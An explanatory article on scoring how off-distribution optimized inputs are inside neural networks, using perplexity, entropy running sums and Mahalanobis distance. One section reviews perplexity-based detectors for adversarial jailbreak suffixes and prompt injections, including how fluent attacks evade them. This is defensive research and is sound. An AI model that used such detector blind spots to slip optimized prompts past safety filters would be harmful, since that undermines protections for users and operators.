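# Measuring how off-distribution a synthesized input is inside a neural network

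## What does it mean for a synthesized input to be off-distribution inside a network?

A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations. Training automatically adjusts their settings using a large body of data, such as photographs or text. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these operations do. One of their older techniques is to pick a part of a network, find an input that drives it strongly, and study that input. Researchers can look for such an input in existing data or construct one by optimization. An input constructed this way is called a *synthesized input*, and one that comes from the kind of data the network trained on is called a *natural input*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, counts image studies of this kind among the foundations of current work on the internal mechanisms of networks.

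Many synthesized inputs are patches of coloured noise or strings of unrelated word fragments, and a network may not process them as it processes ordinary data. If it does not, a researcher who explains the network from its response to them may be explaining behaviour that never occurs in use. This risk motivates *diagnostics*, which are scores meant to express how anomalous an input is, or how anomalous the network's processing of it is. The available diagnostics do not all measure the same thing, and the term "off-distribution" adds to the confusion because it covers several different failures.

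### Units, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is made of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the bias determines how large the weighted sum must be for the unit to output more than zero. This output is the unit's *activation*. Units form layers, and each layer takes its input from the one before. A layer's activations on one input form a list of numbers, or vector, and "internal state" here means this vector. It is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that inputs that share many features, such as pictures of different cats, land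 near one another in that space.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts from a stored vector for each token, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks with two components each. Attention heads bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of ordinary units known as MLP neurons, works on one token's vector at a time. Both components add their output to the vector and leave the rest of it in place. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update for token i at layer l as

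h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where a is the output of the attention heads and f that of the MLP. The running sum h is the *residual stream*. After the last block the model converts it into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

Because heads and neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, many different combinations of them can produce the same vector. Two inputs may therefore lead to nearly the same residual stream state at some layer, or to the same next token, through quite different combinations of heads and neurons.

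### How researchers synthesize an input

One reason to synthesize inputs, even when large collections of real ones exist, is that real images are often ambiguous, as *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) points out. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it might be responding to the bird or to the branch. A synthesized image should contain only what raises the unit's activation.

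For images the basic method is gradient ascent on the pixels. Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on image x. Starting from random noise, a program computes the gradient of a(x), which gives the effect on the activation of a small change to each pixel, and then moves all the pixels a small step in the favourable direction:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a(x(t)) / ∂x(t)

Here ε is the step size, and the program repeats the step until the activation is high enough. Training also uses gradients, but it changes the weights, while this procedure keeps them fixed and changes the input. Without further constraints, the procedure often produces high-frequency patterns that people cannot recognize. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image that a classifier labels "bell pepper" although no one would see a pepper in it. Adding a term that penalizes unnatural images makes the results much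 more recognizable.

Text can't be changed in small steps, because each token must come from a fixed vocabulary. A common workaround is to use the gradient with respect to a token's embedding to estimate which replacement tokens would raise the target most, then try the best candidates and keep a swap that helps. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) used one such method, AutoPrompt, to find five-token prompts that lead a language model to complete simple facts. For naming the continent a place belongs to, one search produced the string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", which goes after the place's name and worked better than sensible phrasings such as "belongs to the continent of". Other searches penalize text to which a language model assigns low probability, which keeps the prompt closer to readable language.

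### Three claims that "off-distribution" runs together

A synthesized input that drives a unit to a high value can be off-distribution in three senses. The *input* can be unusual, in that hardly any real photograph or text resembles it. This sense concerns only the pixels or tokens. The *internal state* can be unusual, in that the vector of activations at some layer is unlike the vectors that natural inputs produce there. The *mechanism* can also be different. The mechanism behind an output or an activation is the set of internal units and connections that causally produce it on a given input, and it differs if the synthesized input gets its effect through units or connections that natural inputs with the same effect do not rely on. The mechanism matters most for drawing conclusions about a network's ordinary behaviour, and it is the hardest of the three to check.

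An unusual input can produce ordinary activations inside a network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues started from white noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a particular natural image or sound. They called the results model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. For ten image-recognition networks, people got worse at naming the object as the matched layer got later, and were close to chance at the latest layers, though the networks still classified the metamers like the originals. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also finds that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognizable, but that metamers matched to several networks at once can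 look natural. Much of what makes single-network metamers look unnatural therefore seems to be specific to the individual network.

Metamers also show that a question about a network's internal state needs to specify a layer. If each stage depends only on the one before, a metamer that matches a natural image at one stage also matches it at every later stage, because the later computation is the same. The earlier stages need not match, and Feather and colleagues found that they generally did not. An input can therefore have an ordinary state and an ordinary mechanism in the later stages while the earlier stages do something they do for no natural image.

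An input that looks ordinary and produces an ordinary internal state may still have reached that state through an unusual mechanism. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and searched for a tiny change to the source that would give it the guide's internal state. They let no pixel value move by more than 10 on a scale of 255, which people barely notice. In a test on 100 random pairs, the network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the label it had given the source. The altered images' internal states also passed as typical of natural images when Sabour and colleagues compared them with those of the guide's neighbours. A picture can therefore look like a car to a person and have the internal state of a normal picture of a dog, so that only the pairing is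 abnormal. Sabour and colleagues did not establish which connections were causally responsible, but the lower layers must have turned a picture of one thing into the representation of another, which they do not do on natural photographs.

Conversely, a very strange input can still be usable. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes a search for strings that look like noise to people but carry the meaning of a natural passage. When language models answered questions about these scrambled passages, they recovered 82.0% of their original accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on a set of mathematical word problems. An odd input therefore doesn't always lead to failed processing. However, these results reveal little about mechanism, because a model can reach a correct answer in more than one way. Kervadec and colleagues found that human and machine-generated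 prompts activate largely different MLP neurons even when the outputs are similar.

An unusual internal state does not necessarily mean that the network is using an unusual mechanism to produce its output. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) addresses this gap for interventions, experiments in which a researcher overwrites part of an internal state and observes the output. It adopts a distinction from Grant and colleagues between harmless and pernicious divergence. Divergence is harmless if the new state differs from natural states only in directions that later layers ignore. It is pernicious if it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive or irrelevant on natural inputs but can determine the output in unusual states. Both kinds put the state far from natural ones, so distance alone cannot distinguish them. A synthesized input changes the state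 through pixels or tokens rather than by overwriting it, but it can cause either kind of divergence.

### A toy example

A network small enough to compute by hand makes the difference between state and mechanism concrete. Let one layer have a state of three numbers, (h1, h2, h3), which on natural inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Both h1 and h2 have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they mostly rise and fall together. The third number, h3, is independent of the other two and has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The output of the network is

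output = ReLU(h1) + 5 · ReLU(h2 − h1 − 1.5)

and h3 plays no part in it. The first term comes from a unit that passes on h1 whenever h1 is positive; call it the h1 unit. The other term comes from a unit that stays silent until h2 exceeds h1 by more than 1.5; call it the gap unit. On natural inputs the difference h2 − h1 has variance 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, hence a standard deviation of about 0.45. The threshold of 1.5 lies some 3.35 standard deviations out, and the gap unit fires on about one natural input in 2,500.

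Now take three inputs, N, A and B, that put the layer into the following states.

| Input | State (h1, h2, h3) | From the h1 unit | From the gap unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A | (2, 2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | (−0.95, 0.95, 0) | 0 | 5 × 0.4 = 2 | 2 |

N is a natural case. A has the same h1 and h2, but its h3 lies ten standard deviations from the mean, where no natural input would put it. Nothing downstream depends on h3, so the network produces the output by the same mechanism as for N, which makes A's unusual state a harmless divergence in Liu and Chen's sense. For B, the h1 unit is inactive and the whole output comes from the gap unit, a rare mechanism that gives the same output. Someone who saw only the outputs could not distinguish the three cases. A good diagnostic for changes of mechanism would separate B from both N and A, despite A's unusual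 h3.

The gap unit resembles the hidden pathways that Liu and Chen built into real language models for testing. Those pathways also consist of units with a threshold, but Liu and Chen set the threshold just above the highest value that any of their test prompts reached, so the pathway never fires on those prompts. The gap unit fires occasionally, and this difference affects the choice of natural inputs to compare with.

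### Reference sets and scores

Diagnostics are used in much the same way whatever they measure. A researcher chooses a *reference set* of natural inputs, computes the score for them and for the synthesized input, and compares the synthesized input's score with the spread of natural scores. A raw score means little without that spread. Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activations matched those of the original far better than the activations of randomly chosen pairs of natural inputs matched each other. It is also good practice to use separate inputs to define "normal" and to measure how much normal inputs vary. Sabour and colleagues took the guide image's 20 nearest neighbours, built their model of the neighbourhood from 15 of them, and scored the altered image alongside the other five and some more distant neighbours.

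The right reference set depends on what one wants to know. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2021) argues that an input is anomalous only relative to a definition of normal, and gives the example of a detector for things that are not hotdogs. A sketch of a hotdog is an anomaly if "normal" means photographs, but not if it means hotdogs. Synthesized inputs raise the same difficulty. Suppose a researcher synthesizes a prompt that activates a neuron for nested brackets. Compared with random text, most of which is prose, the prompt will look very unusual, but so will an ordinary page of computer code. Code is rare in such a sample but may well be in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) makes the same distinction between outliers, which can come from sparse regions of the training distribution,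 and inputs from a different distribution. Rare natural text is therefore a useful control, because if it scores as high as the synthesized prompt, the score has detected only rarity.

For questions about mechanism, it makes sense to compare a synthesized input with natural inputs that have the same effect, such as those that activate the chosen unit most strongly. Comparing it with other natural inputs would mostly show that inputs which activate the unit differ from inputs which do not. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that a unit may respond to several kinds of input, and the nine top images customarily used may all show the same kind. In one classifier, for example, a face unit responded to both human and lion faces. A synthesized input of another, equally natural kind would then wrongly appear off-distribution. Liu and Chen instead record the range of each downstream neuron over all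 their natural prompts with the same output, which captures more of the variety but requires many prompts.

A claim that natural inputs never use a pathway always depends in part on how many natural inputs someone has examined. In the toy example, a reference set of 1,000 natural inputs contains on average 0.4 inputs on which the gap unit fires, and about two in three such sets contain none. A researcher whose set contains none would conclude that B uses a mechanism foreign to natural data. With 100,000 inputs, the same researcher would find around 40 natural cases and call the mechanism rare.

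To compare diagnostics, researchers need many cases with known answers, both positives that the score should flag and negatives that it should not. They usually summarize each diagnostic's performance with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. If two positives score 3 and 5 and three negatives score 1, 2 and 4, the positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank negatives above positives.

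A score may have a poor AUROC only because it measures something other than whether the input came from the training distribution. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and tried to detect pictures of dogs by their Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance of an activation vector from the average natural one, measured in units of the natural spread in each direction. The AUROC was 0.537. The classifier had never needed to separate dogs from cats, so it gave dogs activations similar to those of cats. Although the dog pictures came from outside the training distribution, they produced ordinary internal states, so no measure of distance between states could have done much to detect them.

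High values should be treated with the same suspicion, because they depend on the choice of negatives. If the positives are synthesized inputs and the negatives are random natural ones, a score that responds to any kind of strangeness will do well. Testing whether it responds to a change of mechanism requires negatives like A, which have a strange state but an ordinary mechanism. Liu and Chen included such cases in a small artificial network with a planted hidden pathway. Across all interventions, Mahalanobis distance identified those that depended on the pathway with an AUROC of 0.80, but the threshold that caught 90% of them also flagged 99.6% of the harmless ones.

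## What does the perplexity of a synthesized prompt tell us?

Perplexity is among the cheapest diagnostics for text, because it needs only the probabilities that a language model computes anyway. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the *cross-entropy* of a text, as used here, is its average surprise per token:

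H = −(1/n) · Σ log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_(i−1))

where the sum runs over the n tokens t_1 to t_n. The *perplexity* is exp(H). With natural logarithms, the unit of H is the nat.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short prompt the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The surprises are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 4.61 nats. Their average is 2.25, which gives a perplexity of about 9.5, roughly the same as choosing evenly among nine or ten tokens at each step. The last token contributes about half of the total surprise, so one unlikely token can dominate the score of a short prompt.

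Perplexity corresponds most closely to the unusual input, one of the three senses of "off-distribution". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that the perplexity of a statement under OLMo, a language model with a public training corpus, correlates highly with how often the statement's word sequences appear in that corpus. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable stand-in for how well the training data cover a text when nobody can search the data directly.

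### Length and windows

A perplexity value is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the text. Short texts tend to score higher than long ones from the same source because a model has to predict the first few tokens from almost no context. Their scores also vary more because the surprisal is averaged over fewer tokens. If the surprisals of successive tokens were independent, the standard deviation of their average would be inversely proportional to the square root of the text's length, making it about three times as large for 12-token texts as for 120-token texts.

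In a long text, averaging can hide a short anomalous stretch. A prompt might have 100 ordinary tokens with a mean surprise of 3 nats, followed by 10 strange ones with a mean of 9. Its cross-entropy is then 390/110, or about 3.5 nats, so the strange tokens raise its perplexity only from 20 to 35. *Windowed perplexity* avoids this by dividing the text into consecutive windows, averaging within each, and taking the highest result. If a ten-token window coincides with the strange stretch, the score is 9 nats, a perplexity of about 8,100. If a boundary cuts the stretch in half, the highest window averages only 6 nats, so the result depends on the size and placement of the windows.

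### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Perplexity can also guide the search for a prompt. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) for this purpose. It extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a token-swapping search similar to AutoPrompt. For a prompt t and a target f(t), such as the activation of a neuron, EPO maximizes

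L(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t)

where H(t) is the cross-entropy of the prompt. The penalty weight λ sets how much activation the search will give up to lower the cross-entropy by one nat. At λ = 0 the search ignores fluency.

Since the best λ differs from one target to another, EPO works with several at once. Thompson and colleagues kept eight prompts of 12 tokens, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, the program uses gradients to list 512 promising replacement tokens for each position, then makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token. From these 256 variants, it selects the one with the highest L for each λ. A run lasts 300 rounds. The search easily gets stuck, so every 30 rounds the program keeps only the best prompt for a randomly drawn λ and rebuilds the population from it. The result is a Pareto frontier, a set of prompts for which the search found no alternative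 with both higher fluency and higher activation.

One of Thompson and colleagues' targets was to make "dog" the most likely next token in Pythia-12B, an open language model. Here f is the logit of "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token, so a positive value means the model predicts "dog". They rejected prompts containing "dog", because the search would otherwise often just repeat the word. The table gives five prompts from the frontier, with L for three penalty weights.

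| Prompt (abridged) | Perplexity | H (nats) | f | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range … startle a | 72 | 4.28 | −1.58 | −2.0 | −5.9 | −44.4 |
| animaux can range … startle your | 91 | 4.51 | 0.97 | 0.5 | −3.5 | **−44.1** |
| canine not running is shown … | 208 | 5.34 | 3.24 | 2.7 | **−2.1** | −50.1 |
| canine not running="{{ … | 6,718 | 8.81 | 4.57 | **3.7** | −4.2 | −83.6 |
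| canine reading Bh triv … | 18,840 | 9.84 | 4.62 | 3.6 | −5.2 | −93.8 |

The highest L in each column is in bold. The prompt with perplexity 91 has the highest L when the penalty is strong, and the prompt with perplexity 6,718 does when it is weak. Most of the increase in f occurs by moderate perplexity. Raising perplexity from 72 to 208 increases f by 4.8, while raising it from 208 to 18,840 adds only another 1.4.

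Thompson and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of 12-token slices of the Pile, Pythia's training data, and found a mean of 3.7 nats and a standard deviation of 1.1. Two standard deviations above the mean is 5.9, so they considered prompts below 6 nats to be within the distribution. The mean is equivalent to a perplexity of about 40, and the cut-off to about 400. The first three prompts in the table count as ordinary by this standard, including the third, which reads in full "canine not running is shown by 1. >The". The Pile contains code and stray web text as well as prose, so a threshold high enough to include its more unusual slices will also admit some strange prompts.

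*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for methods like EPO, accepts prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats, a range chosen to match human-written text. The upper limit is a perplexity of about 8,100, twenty times the earlier cut-off. The lower limit is there because very low values often come from prompts that repeat the same word. On a subset of the examples, negative cross-entropy had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings of fluency. Cross-entropy therefore seems to track readability, but a cut-off calibrated for one model, corpus and prompt length does not carry over to another.

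### Fluent prompts, unusual activations

A prompt can have ordinary perplexity and still produce an unusually high activation inside the network. Thompson and colleagues found such prompts for neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. This neuron responds strongly to phrases that introduce an example, such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". They ran EPO 60 times from different random starts and compared the results with the 64 strongest natural examples in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4 nats, close to the average for natural text, the synthesized prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 units above the natural ones.

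The 500 million tokens are only a small part of the Pile, so the rest may contain stronger natural examples. The search was also inconsistent, with the highest activation below 5 nats ranging from 0 to 8.6 across runs. Thompson and colleagues also used EPO to push the residual stream in random directions, 50 at each of seven layers, and compared the results with a scan of 100 million tokens. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO moved the state further in the chosen direction than any natural text in the scan did. When they admitted only prompts below 6 nats, the natural texts did slightly better. Fluency can therefore keep an internal state within its natural range for some targets, but it did not for the "example" neuron.

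Graham and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 205 latents as targets. A latent is a direction in a sparse dictionary, which is a learned set of directions that combine a few at a time to rebuild an activation vector. In the range of 3 to 9 nats, EPO's prompts activated 95% of the latents more strongly than the strongest natural example did. Prompts from GPT-4o, a language model that was given descriptions and natural examples of each latent but had no access to its activations, did so for 17%. The gap suggests that writing natural-sounding prompts about a latent's apparent topic will rarely produce such high activations. However, because the range extends to 9 nats, some of EPO's prompts may have been far from readable, so the evidence about fluent text is weaker than for the "example" neuron.

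A prompt with high perplexity may still activate its target through a pattern found in natural text. In *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), three raters compared optimized prompts for 60 latents with natural examples and scored from 1 to 5 how clearly each prompt showed the latent's pattern. Prompts from an unconstrained search are usually gibberish, a mixture of scripts, punctuation and word fragments. Even so, prompts with higher activations tended to receive higher scores (r = 0.645), and most of those whose activation exceeded that of the strongest natural example contained a recognizable pattern. The strange tokens around the pattern raise the perplexity but may contribute little to the activation.

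### Perplexity as a detector

Security researchers have tested how well perplexity separates natural text from prompts synthesized to make a chatbot misbehave. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) added a 20-token string from Greedy Coordinate Gradient to harmful requests. Their filter flagged any prompt with a higher perplexity than the highest found among the same kind of requests without the string. On five models it caught at least 99% of the optimized prompts, and a version applied to ten-token windows caught practically all of them. But the filters also flagged ordinary instructions: 6% on average for plain perplexity and 9% for the windowed version, with rates above 14% on two of the models.

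*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, explains why such false alarms are likely. Code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so no single threshold may suit every topic. In their test, the filter looked for emails containing strings optimized by beam search, a method that also produces unreadable text. With a window of 20 tokens, it caught 81% of them without flagging any harmless email, and 90.5% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. These rates come from a reference set of only emails, so they give little indication of how the filter would handle code. The filter did poorly against attacks written in readable language, as Shi and colleagues had expected.

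Optimized prompts can be fluent, and overall perplexity may then fail to separate them from natural ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look instead for a lasting change partway through the prompt. Their detector uses the entropy of the model's prediction at each position,

H_t = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. This is the surprise that the model would incur on average if the next token followed its own prediction. Unlike the surprise in the perplexity formula, it does not depend on which token actually follows. A model torn between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats, even if the actual next token is a third one to which it gave almost no chance.

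The detector takes its notion of normal from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede the user's message. It subtracts the median entropy of that text from each value in the message and divides by a robust measure of spread, which gives a standardized value Z_t. It then keeps a running sum that never falls below zero:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + Z_t)

The prompt's score is the highest value that W reaches. For example, the values 0.5, −0.8, 0.3, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.9 give sums of 0.5, 0, 0.3, 1.3, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.2, so the score is 4.2. No single value is remarkable, but the five positive values at the end raise the sum steadily.

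Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on 1,012 optimized prompts from five methods and 1,012 harmless ones. On LLaMA-2-7B, a chat model, it achieved an AUROC of 0.88, while the best-performing windowed perplexity reached 0.77 and overall perplexity only 0.46. The 0.46 isn't a fair measure of perplexity in general, because they chose harmless prompts whose perplexities matched those of the more fluent attacks. On five other models, the detector scored between 0.82 and 0.91. Windowed perplexity did better on one of them, Vicuna-7B, scoring 0.85 to the detector's 0.82.

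The improvement comes more from the running sum than from entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same sum to ordinary token surprise, the AUROC on LLaMA-2-7B rose to 0.92. When they scored prompts by the single highest value instead, it fell to 0.78 for surprise and 0.71 for entropy. So the order in which surprising tokens occur carries information that is lost in the average. But a running sum can also grow because a prompt is long, and the researchers matched prompts on perplexity, not length.

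All of these tests count a prompt as positive if an optimizer produced it. A high AUROC shows that optimized prompts can be detected from the model's predictions. None of the tests checked whether the network processed those prompts by a different mechanism.

### Comparisons with internal distances

Comparisons suggest that perplexity can't replace measurements inside the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a model to summarize BBC news articles and gave it texts from other sources. They compared how well these texts could be identified from the perplexity of the model's summaries and from the Mahalanobis distance of the summaries' average final-layer vectors. For forum posts and dialogues, perplexity had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.91, and the distance had AUROCs of at least 0.97. For articles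 from CNN and the Daily Mail, which are closer to the training data, the distance still had an AUROC of at least 0.94, but perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.42 because these summaries tended to have lower perplexity than those of BBC articles.

Ren and colleagues measured the perplexity of the model's output, not its input, which helps explain the failure. Their model often summarized CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted", which is useless as a summary. A model can give a stock phrase like that a high probability because its output no longer depends on the article.

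For a synthesized prompt, the relevant figure is the perplexity of the input, and there the ranking can reverse, with perplexity ahead of Mahalanobis distance. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested Pythia-160M, a small relative of Pythia-12B, on five collections of text that differ from the Pile. Perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.78 and Mahalanobis distance one of 0.68. Both recognized Twitter posts almost perfectly. On posts from the forum 4chan, perplexity scored 0.65 and Mahalanobis distance 0.35, which means that the 4chan posts tended to lie closer to the average state than the Pile texts did. On a collection of reports, the distance was slightly ahead, at 0.55 against 0.48. Each score can therefore miss texts that the other flags. Both studies used natural texts as their off-distribution examples, so the results concern changes of topic and style and do not show how the two scores would compare on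 optimized prompts.

### What perplexity leaves open about mechanism

Perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the prompt's tokens, not on which units and connections produce the activation under study. Two different mechanisms that lead to the same predictions along the prompt therefore give the same perplexity.

The separation is even sharper if a researcher reads the activation at the last token, as Cardoso and colleagues do. Pythia and most other current language models process text from left to right, so the probability of the last token depends only on computations at earlier positions. The computation at the last position affects only the prediction of the token after the prompt. If a hidden pathway fired only there, the prompt's perplexity would not change. The entropy detector has the same limitation, because it scores the predictions made before each token. EPO also allows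 a second model to compute the cross-entropy, if it divides text into the same tokens, and the score then involves no computation by the network under study.

Cardoso and colleagues give a reason to think this matters less for latents than for behaviour. A search for a prompt that elicits some behaviour can succeed in several ways, whereas a search that targets a latent specifies where in the network the effect must occur. In their view, this makes the result mechanistically specific by construction. The argument is right about where the effect occurs, but it doesn't cover how the prompt produces it. A latent or neuron receives input from many earlier units, and a synthesized prompt may activate it through a combination that natural text never uses. Thompson and colleagues hoped for an extension of EPO that would find prompts activating the same feature through different upstream circuits,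 which would be pointless if the target fixed the circuit.

We can't determine from a prompt's perplexity whether it activates a neuron through the usual mechanism. One fluent prompt for the "example" neuron ends in "(ie example, if" and has a cross-entropy of 3.81 nats (a perplexity of 45) and an activation of 6.71. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron checks for several phrases and responds more strongly when they occur together. If so, the mechanism may be the natural one with several of its usual inputs active at once. But the stacked phrases might also bring in connections that a plain "for example" does not use. A fluent prompt that pushes the activation beyond its natural range could also trigger a hidden pathway after the neuron, like those of Liu and Chen.

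Sometimes a reader can guess from a prompt's words that it produces the target output in an unintended way. In one test by Graham and colleagues, EPO had to change a sentence in a story about a healthcare plan so that the model would call the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The change was supposed to make the plan seem hasty, but EPO inserted "shingles" and "fever", which suggest a rash on the skin. Its sentence was gibberish, but a grammatical sentence about an outbreak of shingles could presumably exploit the same double meaning, and its low perplexity would not reveal the problem.

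Perplexity is more useful for choosing a reference set. A researcher can select natural texts that also activate the target strongly and that have the same length and similar perplexity to the synthesized prompt, much as Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched their harmless prompts. If a measurement inside the network still separates the synthesized prompt from these texts, a difference in perplexity cannot explain the separation.

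## What do activation norms and Mahalanobis distances tell us?

The simplest measurements inside a network describe a layer's activation vector by its length, or by its distance from the vectors that natural inputs produce. The length, or *norm*, of a vector h with D components is

‖h‖ = √(h1² + h2² + … + hD²)

An unusually large activation norm might suggest that an optimizer has pushed the layer beyond its normal range. But the norm doesn't depend on the activation vector's direction, so it can't show whether that direction is normal for the layer.

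The *Mahalanobis distance* takes direction into account. For a single unit, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For D units, it also requires the covariance matrix Σ, a D × D table with each unit's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere. A positive covariance means that two units tend to rise and fall together. If μ is the mean of the reference activations, then

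d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The formula is easier to read in terms of principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the reference activations are uncorrelated. Let c_k be the displacement of h from the mean along component k, and λ_k the variance of the reference activations along it. Then

d² = Σ c_k² / λ_k

where the sum runs over all D components. A displacement counts for more if natural inputs vary little in that direction.

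The squared distance is closely related to a likelihood. A normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ has the density

p(h) = (2π)^(−D/2) · |Σ|^(−1/2) · exp(−d²/2)

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p(h) = d²/2 + (1/2) · log |Σ| + (D/2) · log 2π

Only the first term depends on h, so ranking activations by distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the fitted distribution.

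In a large layer, even natural activations lie far from the mean. Each component contributes 1 to d² on average, so d² averages D and a typical distance is about √D. In a layer with 4,096 units, that is about 64, and under a normal distribution nearly all natural activations would lie between 62 and 66. A distance of 30 would be as abnormal as one of 100, even though its likelihood under that distribution is higher. It therefore makes sense to look for unusually small distances as well as large ones.

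### Scoring the toy example

In the toy network, h1 produces the output for the natural input N and for A, while the gap unit produces the same output for B. The first two rows of the table give their norms and exact Mahalanobis distances. The other rows give the distances computed with common approximations to the covariance.

| Score | N | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 2.83 | 3.00 | 1.34 |
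| Mahalanobis distance | 2.05 | 10.2 | 4.25 |
| … with diagonal covariance | 2.83 | 10.4 | 1.34 |
| … with 10% shrinkage | 2.12 | 4.20 | 3.39 |
| … from two principal components and residual | 2.05 | 3.77 | 4.25 |
| … from one principal component and residual | 2.05 | 2.18 | 0.97 |

The norm does not identify B as unusual. B has the shortest vector of the three, because it is unusual in the opposite signs of h1 and h2, not in the size of either. The Mahalanobis distance is sensitive to this because the difference between h1 and h2 has a low variance on natural inputs. B is 4.25 standard deviations from the mean, and only about one natural input in 2,300 lies further out. But A, which uses the natural mechanism, is more than twice as far from the mean as B.

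A gets its high score because h3 varies so little on natural inputs. Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions with the least natural variance, whether or not later layers use them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) defines the *behavioral null-space* of a computation as the set of changes that leave its output the same for every state in a given set. The h3 direction belongs to the toy network's null-space. We can't tell this from μ or Σ, because both are computed from the activations alone, without the weights that process them next.

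### Estimating the covariance

The toy example assumes that the true covariance is known, but in practice researchers have to estimate it. A layer with 4,096 units has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances. If there are fewer reference activations than units, the estimated matrix has no inverse. A generalized inverse lets the calculation run but doesn't solve the problem, because it puts every reference activation at exactly the same distance from the mean.

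Mahalanobis distances can still mislead when the covariance is estimated from somewhat more samples than units. Suppose a researcher estimates the covariance of 4,096 normally distributed units from 8,192 samples. Those samples have distances of about 64, but new natural inputs have distances of about 90, because the estimate fits chance variation in the original samples. A synthesized input with a distance of 90 would look highly abnormal compared with the original samples, even though its distance is typical of new natural inputs. Comparing it with natural inputs that were not used in the estimate avoids this error.

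The number of samples needed depends on the layer. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted normal distributions to the activations of 768-unit layers and used them to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. Accuracy stopped improving at around 1,000 reference sentences. At 15 tokens per sentence, that is about 20 activation vectors per unit. At the same ratio, a 4,096-unit layer would need about 80,000 tokens, though tokens from the same sentence are not independent, and a different task may need more.

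A *diagonal covariance* reduces the number of estimates by keeping each unit's variance and setting all covariances to zero. In the toy example, this makes B appear closer to the mean than N, because B's h1 and h2 are each well within their normal range and only their combination is odd. Li, Zhu and colleagues found a similar loss in a real model, where accuracy was 83.0% with the full covariance and 75.5% with a diagonal one. Using a single variance for all units, which amounts to using plain distance from the mean, gave 75.2%. Nearly all the benefit of the Mahalanobis distance over plain distance therefore came from the correlations between units.

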